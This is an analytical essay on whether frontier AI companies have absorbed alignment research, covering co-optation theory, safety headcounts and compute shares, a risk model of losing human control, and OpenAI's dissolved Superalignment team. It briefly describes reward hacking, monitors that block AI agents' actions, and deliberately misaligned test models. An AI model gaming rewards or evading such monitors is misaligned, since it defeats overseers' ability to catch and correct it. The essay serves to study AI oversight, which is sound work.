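# Alignment Research Inside Frontier AI Companies: Its Absorption, Its Influence and Its Limits

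## What would it mean for AI companies to absorb alignment research?

Alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. It began largely among philosophers, independent writers and small non-profit groups. Many alignment researchers now work for frontier companies, which train models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some observers call this co-optation, arguing that the companies hired their critics and gained a reputation for care while giving up little. Others think the researchers went where the decisions are made and have been changing the companies from within. The fact that researchers took these jobs is consistent with both views. Sociologists have argued since the 1940s about how to tell whether a movement has won or been absorbed by its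 opponents, and their work provides most of the tools for studying this question.

### What the researchers do

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that a superintelligent AI could turn out so well or so badly that alignment work has to come first. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape human control and drive humanity extinct. In 2016 a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into things an engineer could work on. It listed five:

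- negative side effects (a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room)
- reward hacking (a system finds a way to score well without doing the task)
- scalable oversight (supervising a system when checking everything it does would cost too much)
- safe exploration (learning by trial and error without a disastrous trial)
- distributional shift (behaving sensibly in conditions unlike those of training)

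"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had several authors who worked at Google or OpenAI, and its first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. So it is a little too simple to say that outsiders built the field and companies later took it over, since company staff worked on its technical side from early on.

That agenda led to work on whether a developer has given a system the right objective and whether the trained system actually pursues it. Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal mechanisms, and AI control researchers design ways to constrain a model that might misbehave.

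Preparedness work differs from alignment research, though the same department often does both. It involves testing models for capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm, such as cyberattack or weapons design, and setting the safeguards those capabilities require. Even a model that is perfectly aligned, in the sense that it does what its user wants, could be dangerous because the user might want help building a weapon.

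An in-house safety team consists of the employees who work on alignment research, risk testing or safeguards. Companies divide the labour differently, but the team's work on an ordinary model launch is roughly as follows. While the model is still training, the team tests intermediate versions for early signs of a jump in ability. Once a near-final version exists, testers measure whether it can do dangerous things, such as find and exploit software flaws or help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. They have to push hard because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Colleagues look for misbehaviour such as deception or cheating on tasks. Others build safeguards, including classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), and then attack them, which is called red-teaming. The team compares its results with the company's safety framework, the published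 rules that link a model's abilities to the protections it needs, and sends its findings to whoever has release authority, the power to delay or stop a launch. It also writes much of the system card, the safety report published with the model. The team usually has to do all this by a launch date that someone else set.

Much of this is also ordinary product work. A model that follows instructions is safer and sells better, and a filter that catches abuse spares the company trouble with customers and courts. The number of safety staff is therefore a poor measure of their influence.

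### Critics on the payroll

Someone who believes advanced AI could be catastrophic has reason to distrust frontier companies, but also reason to join one, because these companies have the strongest models, the computing power to study them, and the meetings where executives decide what to release. People keep this belief after they join, so the same person can work for a company and think it is doing something reckless.

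Employees of this kind have influenced their employers before. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats researchers, engineers, academics and campaigners, particularly those in corporate and academic labs, as an independent group with its own views, and credits their activism with informing international negotiations and changing corporate strategy. The best-known case from that period is Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against it in 2018, and Google let the contract lapse. Most of them were not safety staff, and the issue was military use, so the episode suggests only that employees with scarce skills can sometimes get their way when they act together.

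Safety researchers also have an audience outside the company. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community, based on its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with disproportionate influence on policy. Many company researchers seem to belong to this community, so a colleague at a rival lab or a non-profit may matter to them as much as their own manager does. That could keep them honest, but it could also mean that they share blind spots with the outsiders who might hold them to account, which is the monoculture risk Ahmed and colleagues had in mind.

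### Incumbents, challengers and the rules of the field

*Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (Fligstein and McAdam, 2010) provides the most general tool, the strategic action field. This is a middle-sized social arena, such as an industry, a profession or one office of a firm, whose members watch one another and act on shared understandings. These understandings concern what is at stake, who holds which position, which moves count as legitimate, and how each actor interprets what the others do. Fields nest inside one another, so a division is a field inside a firm, which is itself part of the field of its industry.

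Incumbents have disproportionate influence in a field, and its rules reflect their interests. Challengers have less privileged positions and can usually describe a different way of running the field. Most of the time they still conform, because they depend on the existing order to survive and a failed challenge could ruin them. Many fields also have governance units, which are internal bodies that oversee compliance with the rules, such as trade associations and police internal affairs divisions. Fligstein and McAdam expect these units to reflect the incumbents' influence and defend the status quo, whatever reasons were given for creating them.

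In quiet times, incumbents imitate challengers, co-opt them or merge with them, and undermine those who seem too threatening. In a crisis, they can rally other incumbents, mobilise the field's governance units, call on the state, or make concessions, perhaps even admitting some challengers to the ruling coalition to prevent a general revolt. Fligstein and McAdam say that such adjustments change the field without transforming it. Sometimes a powerful outsider, usually the state, restores order and imposes conditions in return. Transformation, in which power relations are rebuilt around the challengers' view, is probably the rarest outcome. It becomes more likely when there is an unusually violent outside shock, when some incumbents or their allies defect, or when nearly all challengers unite.

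In frontier AI, the companies are the incumbents. They own the computing power and the models, and the prevailing rules (release often, test before release, publish a safety report, compete on capability) suit them fairly well. Alignment researchers are challengers to the extent that they want different rules, for instance that no company should train a more capable model until it can show that it controls its current one. Each company is also a field in itself, where safety, research and product staff compete for computing power and influence over the schedule, and a safety committee closely resembles a governance unit.

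Fligstein and McAdam's distinction between incumbents and challengers fits AI companies imperfectly, because the same person can be both. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety and then built an incumbent, and a safety lead can be a challenger to the product division but an incumbent to an academic critic. A deeper problem is that the theory makes absorption hard to identify. Fligstein and McAdam expect dependent challengers to avoid open conflict, so a quiet safety team might be content or might be waiting for an opportunity. They also treat concessions as business as usual, so almost anything the researchers obtain short of a revolution could count as absorption. An investigator can use the theory to decide where to look, but it is poor at separating real concessions from token ones.

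### Sharing power, or sharing the look of it

Philip Selznick's 1949 book, *TVA and the Grass Roots*, deals with that sorting problem. The Tennessee Valley Authority was a federal agency, founded in 1933, that built dams and produced electricity and fertiliser in a poor part of the American South. It advertised its work as grass-roots democracy, carried out through local institutions. Selznick asked what the agency got from those institutions and what it gave up to them. He defined co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure of an organization" to avert threats to its stability or existence (quoted in Betz 1964, *Philip Selznick*).

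The definition covers two different bargains. In formal co-optation, an organisation that needs legitimacy or help reaching the public gives people visible positions, some of the administrative chores and a share of the responsibility for its power, but keeps the real decisions for itself. Selznick put in this class the voluntary farmers' associations that the TVA set up for its programmes. In informal co-optation, an organisation makes real concessions to someone strong enough to hurt it. The TVA handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their extension services, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby of better-off farmers. The TVA gained political protection, and in exchange its agricultural staff took up the Farm Bureau's causes, fought other New Deal agencies that worked in the valley, and helped weaken a policy of keeping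 broad strips of reservoir shore publicly owned.

So absorption in Selznick's sense can change the organisation doing the absorbing, and not always for the better. The 2021 chapter *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* stresses the darker half of his account, in which leaders invite others to share power while signalling legitimacy and working to reproduce their own power. *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, an analysis of five years of performance data from 500 organisations, offers some statistical support for the other half, the claim that network partners can bend an organisation towards its more advantaged clientele. Those were partners of public bodies, which are very different from employees of a technology company, but organisations and their partners do seem to influence each other.

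In a frontier company, formal co-optation would give safety researchers impressive titles. They would write the system card, brief regulators and share the blame when something goes wrong, while executives chose the launch date without them. Under informal co-optation, the company would give a research lead a real say because it needs to keep that person's team. Selznick expected real power-sharing to stay unofficial, since acknowledging it openly would undercut the formal authority. If he was right, the arrangements a company publicises most may give researchers the least power, and there may be few documents showing where they have real influence.

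In *Power Games*, Holdo argues that even if elites always act to keep their power, co-optation may be the wrong choice for them when they need legitimacy, because cooperation generates legitimacy in a way that co-optation does not. A movement that can confer legitimacy therefore has bargaining power. A company that wants the trust of governments and of worried recruits might then have selfish reasons to give its safety team real authority. The argument's weak point for AI is that it requires outsiders to be able to tell whether a safety team has that authority.

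### Accepted, and then what?

William Gamson, in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), studied 53 American groups that challenged some established power between 1800 and 1945. He recorded whether each group's opponent came to accept it as a legitimate voice, for example by consulting it or giving its members positions, and whether the people it spoke for won the new advantages it had sought. A group could achieve both, neither, or just one of the two, which makes four possible outcomes.

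| Outcome | Accepted? | Won what it asked for? | What it would look like for alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | Companies consult them and adopt the safeguards they want |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | Companies hire and praise them; practice stays the same |
| Pre-emption | No | Yes | Companies adopt the safeguards and shut the researchers out |
| Collapse | No | No | Companies ignore them and the effort fades |

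Gamson defines co-optation more narrowly than Selznick, as recognition without results, and this is what critics of the AI companies usually mean by it. Of the 53 groups in his sample, 20 won both recognition and results (full response), 22 won neither (collapse), 6 won results without recognition (pre-emption), and 5 were co-opted, the least common outcome. This is weak evidence about AI, but it suggests that co-optation needs to be shown case by case.

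The second question is hard to answer because a group may get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to the group. Some of what alignment researchers ask for, such as models that do as users intend, is also what customers pay for, so companies might have provided it anyway. Researchers also want different things. One who wanted better tests may consider the present arrangements a success, while one who wanted companies to stop building larger models would consider them a failure.

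### Leaving and speaking up

Gamson analyses groups, but individual employees also face a choice, which Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) describes as one between exit and voice. Exit means quitting the organisation or, for a customer, switching to a competing product. Voice means pressing for change from within. Exit is usually easier, because voice takes time and effort and may achieve nothing. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, keeps people inside and arguing when they could leave.

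A credible threat to leave gives weight to a complaint, but actual departures can deprive an organisation of its most effective critics. Hirschman's starting case was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries, partly because the customers who would have complained most had switched to road transport.

An AI safety researcher who leaves a company may lose access to the models they study, and sometimes a good deal of company stock. The obvious next employer is often another frontier company, so the first firm loses a critic but the researcher stays in the industry. Unless a contract forbids it, a departing researcher can also explain the resignation in public, which combines exit with a last use of voice.

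### Five tests

The ideas above suggest five questions that can be answered, at least in part, from the record. Answering them does not require knowing whether a company's executives mean well, which nobody can observe directly. The first four are about power, which was Selznick's concern, and the fifth is Gamson's question about results.

1. Who controls the resources? Alignment research needs staff, access to unreleased models and a great deal of computing power. What a company delivers counts for more than what it announces, as the history of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company founded in 2023 and dissolved the next year, makes plain.
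2. Who sets the research agenda? Influence is more plausible where researchers choose questions whose answers could embarrass their employer, and get to finish the work. An agenda that drifts towards whatever the next product needs would favour the co-optation reading, though the overlap between safety and product work will blur many cases.
3. Who can stop a release? A right on paper is worth something. Much better evidence is an occasion when somebody used it and the company lost money or time as a result.
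4. Who may speak? This covers publication review, contracts that bind people after they leave, and what happens to those who object internally. Without voice, outsiders cannot learn the answers to the other questions.
5. What has company practice changed? Here the evidence must show a before and an after, a plausible link to the researchers, and some reason to think the company would not have made the change anyway.

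## How much alignment research is done inside the companies, and why did it move there?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors in 2016, three from Google and one each from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Companies and universities could still do this work together because it didn't yet need much money. The next year, staff at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Companies later used that method to train chat assistants, which made a piece of alignment research part of their products.

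Two of the six authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, moved from Google to OpenAI and then helped to found Anthropic in 2021. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, links their departure from OpenAI to disputes about its direction after it took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and describes a fear of "industrial capture" among staff, including Olah. Amodei's account of the split suggests one reason some people with that fear started another company. His group believed that models keep getting better as developers put more computing power (compute) into them. If so, safety researchers without much compute will always be studying weaker models than the ones that worry them.

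### Counting the researchers

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, three of which had closed, and estimates each one's staff in full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one). The 67 active organisations had an estimated 604 full-time equivalents in total. The analysis counts roughly another 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy.

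Of the 604 people counted, 40 work at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Together they make up 90 people, about 15% of the field. The largest employer on the list is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50, and METR, a non-profit that tests what models can do, has about 30. On this count, most technical safety research happens outside the frontier companies.

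These numbers are rough, though. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, which probably leaves out many of the people who build safeguards or test for dangerous capabilities. He also says he may have missed many company staff who work on safety some of the time. One reader was surprised at how small the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were, and another put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. The list has no entry for xAI.

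Even if McAleese undercounted the people working inside the four companies, they would probably still be a minority of the field. If the count of 514 people outside the companies is right, doubling the in-house figure gives the companies 26% of the field and tripling it gives them 34%. To reach half, they would need nearly six times as many people as McAleese found, and an error that large seems unlikely for 2025.

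The trend over time is harder to measure. McAleese estimated about 300 technical researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, but he listed more organisations the second time, so some of the doubling reflects better coverage. A reader noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upwards and suggested that the current total might also be 50–100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change of method. His new model gives each organisation its 2025 size for every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. That can't be right, and it means the data can't show how any one company's team grew. The method also inflates the early totals. His curve shows about 50 people in 2015, but a reader remembered at most 30, and McAleese accepted the objection. His growth rate of 21% a year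 is therefore probably too low for the whole decade. Another reader estimated that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30–40% a year, which would mean that safety's share of AI research was shrinking even as the field grew.

The in-house share may well have risen since then. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. A safety team of 40 that grew in proportion would now have about 225 people. It is unclear whether Anthropic's safety team grew that much, since a company whose sales are rising quickly also hires many more salespeople.

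### What the companies offer

The most obvious attraction is access to the models. Outsiders can usually study a model only after its release, through an interface the company controls. Employees can examine it during training and watch how the company uses it in its own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives some idea of the scale of that use. According to Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 actions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a second system that reviews activity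 afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passes about 50 of them to humans. Some of the blocks are presumably false alarms, but this material is very valuable to someone who studies how agents misbehave, and a university can't produce it. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, which would narrow the gap for the few people chosen.

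The companies also have a lot of compute. *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI*, by the non-profit Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's compute at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and estimates that Anthropic probably had more than 1 million at the end of 2025. One per cent of Anthropic's compute would be equivalent to at least 10,000 H100s, more than a university research group is likely to have.

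Pay is also very unequal, mostly because of equity. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for a planned sale of shares to the public. The filing values outstanding stock options at $98.2 billion as of 30 June, IBTimes UK reports, or about $18.5 million for each of 5,300 employees. That average is misleading because people who joined early, some of whom may have left, probably hold much of the total. The $23.7 billion in restricted stock (shares that staff receive in stages as they stay) that Anthropic has yet to record as an expense might be a better guide to what a newer employee can expect. It will be recorded over an average of about two years and comes to around $4.5 million per employee. Both figures depend on accounting estimates of the share price, and neither is specific to safety researchers.

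Universities, charities and government institutes have no shares to offer their staff. The British government launched the body that became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, a large sum for a public research body in this field. That money would cover the average unrecorded stock award of about 30 Anthropic employees.

Money does not explain the early moves well, however. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was written in 2016, mostly by researchers who had joined Google and OpenAI long before anyone could have counted on sums like these, and Anthropic's founders left an established company for a new one. Pay probably explains more about who joins now and who stays.

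The last reason researchers join the companies is to be near the decisions. An employee who finds something alarming in an unreleased model can tell the people who are about to release it, while an outsider often finds out too late to affect the launch. This access matters most to researchers who think the next few models are the dangerous ones, though it is only useful if the people in charge listen.

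### Six per cent of research compute

Headcounts are an incomplete measure of research that depends on chips. The best current figure for the compute a company gives its safety researchers comes from the same Anthropic post. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. The share was about 12% in the part of that research carried out by AI, so it must have been less than 6% in the rest.

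Soni reports that when work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and for that reason called the figures conservative. The rule is a sensible guard against overstating safety work, but the company still decides what counts as equal. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, could be classified as either safety or capability work.

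The 6% estimate also relies on best-effort labels for a single week, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The safety share would have been lower if a big training run fell in that week, and higher if the week was quiet. Gan also quotes Anthropic's registration statement, which says that the company plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so there may be no ongoing record to check the 6% against. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the draft registration statement didn't disclose what Anthropic had spent on safety research, though it warned investors that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

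The 6% is also a share of research compute, which is only part of the total. From Anthropic's accounts, Gan estimates that paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more covered research, model development, internal use and free users. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts the total compute and infrastructure expense for those six months at $8.95 billion. If research took 73% of that, and July's 6% was typical, safety research used about $390 million of compute in half a year. The true figure is probably lower, because part of the 73% went to free users. Even half of $390 million would be much more than most outside groups could spend.

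The sum is very large but the share is small, so each side of the argument about co-optation can cite the figure that supports it. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured. In a 2024 article that Gan cites, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These figures use different denominators, but the 6% share is far below both. Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if the industry agreed to slow down.

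### Who should give up the chips?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks which would hurt customers less for the same reduction in risk: taking more compute for safety from customers or from capability researchers. He used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the code, and says he checked the output.

In Gan's model, a single lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator chooses the split that minimizes the chance of permanently losing human control over AI. The regulator must also keep the loss of services to customers within a budget and delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The model's "takeoff period" runs from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms the top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research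 and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

The danger at any moment is

λ = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

where h is the monthly risk of having a model that capable at all, k is the risk of each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first risk grows if the lab lingers at a given level and the second doesn't. Adding about 0.69 to S halves all later danger. Gan assumes that half of safety learning happens without any dedicated compute, and that the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

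If the compute comes from customers, they get less service in the meantime, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays everything but leaves the customers' share unchanged. Halving the research share adds only about four months to the 18 months, partly because compute keeps growing. Delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level, but it also prolongs the time spent at that level. In Gan's calibration, the extra time to build knowledge has the larger effect, and a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

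When the takeoff period ends, the lab no longer needs its capability research and can give those chips to customers, so finishing late has a further cost. The size of that cost decides whether it is cheaper to take compute from customers or from capability research. If customers can use all the freed chips immediately, finishing late is expensive and taking compute from customers is cheaper. If they can use none of them, taking it from capability research is cheaper. The two cost the same if customers receive 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period.

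The table gives Gan's results when customers may lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have had during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

| Rule | Research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Fixed shares, customers pay | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Fixed shares, research may pay too (customers can't use the freed chips) | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
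| Shares vary, customers pay | 50% | over a third at first, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% |

Here, when the lab moves compute to safety research matters more than where that compute comes from. Safety knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and taking compute from customers early harms them little because the models are still relatively weak. Letting the lab cut capability research as well improves on the last row by less than one percentage point. With a much larger service budget, the lab should slow capability research too, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more.

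The 75% is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he starts from 25% instead, the same kind of rule lowers the risk to about 14%. Whether capability research or customers should give up compute is sensitive to things nobody has measured well, so the model is more useful for showing what the choice depends on than for making it. Gan values services by the square root of their quantity. If extra services lose value faster than that (he tries a fourth root), capability research should give up compute regardless of what happens to the freed chips. If they lose value more slowly, customers should give it up in every case.

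In Gan's baseline, once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, taking extra safety compute from it is cheaper than taking it from paying customers, however many of the freed chips customers could use. Anthropic used at least 73% of its compute for everything except paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. He acknowledges that free users and internal use could put the true research share below 64%. He also points out that Anthropic says demand for its compute has exceeded supply, which suggests that it already turns away paying work to keep chips in research. If he is right, safety researchers who want more chips are competing mainly with colleagues building the next model.

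The model can't predict whether they would win, because its lab has no aims of its own and does what the regulator says. Even then, the regulator has trouble with work that advances both safety and capability. Gan tests fixed rules that a regulator must choose before knowing how safety research works. When safety work doesn't also advance capability, this ignorance adds at most 1.1 percentage points of catastrophe risk across his variants. When it does, it adds 7 to 11 points. Anyone auditing such a rule would need to tell the two kinds of work apart, and Anthropic's tie-breaking convention is an early attempt to do so. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to internal controls and outside auditors but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

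## What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team?

On 5 July 2023, three years before that accord, OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the problem 20% of the compute it had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later. People disagree about what the 20% meant, although the promise should be easy to check because, unlike most promises about safety research, it came with both a number and a deadline.

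### A four-year plan

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the Superalignment team and announced it in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. They expected training on human preferences, the usual method for chat assistants, to stop working once a model's output was too hard for people to judge. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems.

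The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to have it do alignment research at scale. To align that first system, the team would use other AI systems to help evaluate work that people couldn't evaluate, search its behaviour and internals for problems, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether these checks caught them.

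Leike said that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined the Superalignment team. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) also quotes him as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The announcement described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT.

### Weak teachers and strong students

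The team's best-known result came out in December 2023. Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a superhuman model, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the human's place and asked whether it could usefully teach a large one. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on the correct answers to a task.
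2. Have the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find its ceiling.

They then measured how much of the distance between supervisor and ceiling the student had covered:

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 90%. A student that gets 75% has recovered half the gap, and one that only copies the supervisor has recovered none. The large student model may do better than copying, because it has already learned a lot from its initial training and the labels may only need to show it which task to do.

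Burns and colleagues tried this with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times the compute of the smallest. On 22 standard language tests, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 (a 2019 model) typically recovered about half the gap. They then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for keeping its own answer when it disagrees with the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap typically recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

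The results were weaker on chess puzzles. Students learned almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, though training in stages helped, with each model supervising a slightly larger one. Results were worst on the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%. Companies use this kind of prediction to train assistants, and Burns and colleagues concluded that the standard training method would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. OpenAI let its staff publish this conclusion about the technique behind its main product, which is some evidence of the team's independence.

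The experiment also differs from the real problem in ways that probably make its results too optimistic. The large models were trained on human writing that included examples of human-level performance on these tasks, but a superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work. A future model might also predict human supervisors' judgments so well that it copies their mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them yet.

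### The board crisis and the resignations

By the time the paper appeared, the team had in practice lost Sutskever, one of its two leaders. He also sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever voted for this and gave Altman the news. Most of what the public knows about his reasons comes from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified that he had spent a year collecting evidence of what he considered Altman's dishonesty. He also said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can). His document of evidence was 52 pages long. Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam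 Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) reports that Altman defended his honesty in the same trial.

OpenAI's staff rebelled against the firing. Sutskever said he regretted his part in it and voted to reinstate Altman, who was back within days. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, though he formally remained an employee for another six months. Some press reports said he was still leading the team remotely. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people close to the team who said Sutskever had no access to its work and no role in directing it.

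Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike posted "I resigned" within hours (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). Sutskever praised the company's progress and wrote that he expected it to build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Three days later, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about core priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that news of the team's dissolution came out the same day. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other parts of the company.

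### What was the 20% a share of?

Four days after that, Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never kept its promise. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, all anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares or both. They all said that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between reviews, but the sources said that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

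Two people have supported parts of this account under their own names. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". William Saunders, who had left OpenAI earlier in 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that the team's heads and many of its main researchers had struggled to get enough resources before they quit (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). Saunders left before the team's final months, so he may have known about those only through former colleagues.

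The pledge itself was vague enough to allow several answers. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or a per cent or two at first and most of it in the last year. The wording does settle one question that many readers got wrong. The base was the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that base stayed fixed while the company grew. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI estimates, so a fixed fifth of the 2023 amount shrinks quickly as a share of the total:

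share after t years = 20% / 4^t

The table applies the same growth rate to the different readings, assuming that it held from July 2023 until July 2026.

| Reading of the pledge | July 2023 | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything, however much OpenAI grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 compute, in every year | 20% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.3% |
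| A fifth in total, spread evenly (5% a year) | 5% | 1.25% | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| A fifth in total, mostly at the end (2% a year, then 14%) | 2% | 0.5% | 0.13% | 0.2% |

The result depends less on the growth rate than on how one reads the pledge. According to OpenAI figures reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, the company's capacity was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Its electrical power therefore about tripled each year, not counting the gains from more efficient chips. At threefold growth, the second row becomes 6.7%, 2.2% and 0.7%, still far below a fifth. The meaning of "secured" could make a larger difference. If OpenAI was counting chips it had contracted for but not yet received, the base could have been several times larger than what it was running in July 2023, and every figure below the first row would rise in proportion.

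Even the fixed version was a lot of hardware for one team. If Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents describes the end of 2025, and compute grew fourfold a year, OpenAI had about 53,000 in July 2023. A fifth of that would have been between 10,000 and 11,000, or more than 400 for each of the 25 people still on the team at the end.

Newspapers and academics mostly understood the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's total compute. The South China Morning Post described it that way in 2023, and Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, took it to mean 20% of the company's computing resources for this team. In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked in a letter from Senator Schatz's office whether OpenAI would dedicate 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety". Their wording was looser than OpenAI's original promise, which left room for a loose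 reply. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would uphold its commitment to spend 20% on safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He added that the company had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across OpenAI, not just one team.

Kwon has a point about the team, since the announcement called Superalignment the "chief basic research bet" and said that many other teams would contribute. But it promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to safety in general, and described work on current models as separate. If OpenAI counts the filters and tests for its ordinary products towards the 20%, it is counting work that the 2023 announcement left out.

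### Why did OpenAI let the team go?

On the most literal reading, OpenAI hasn't broken its promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and it could still spend most of the compute at the end. This defence isn't very persuasive. If OpenAI had planned to spend the compute late, it could have told the team, and by Kahn's account it never did. It then dissolved the team, which it had called its chief bet, with more than three years left.

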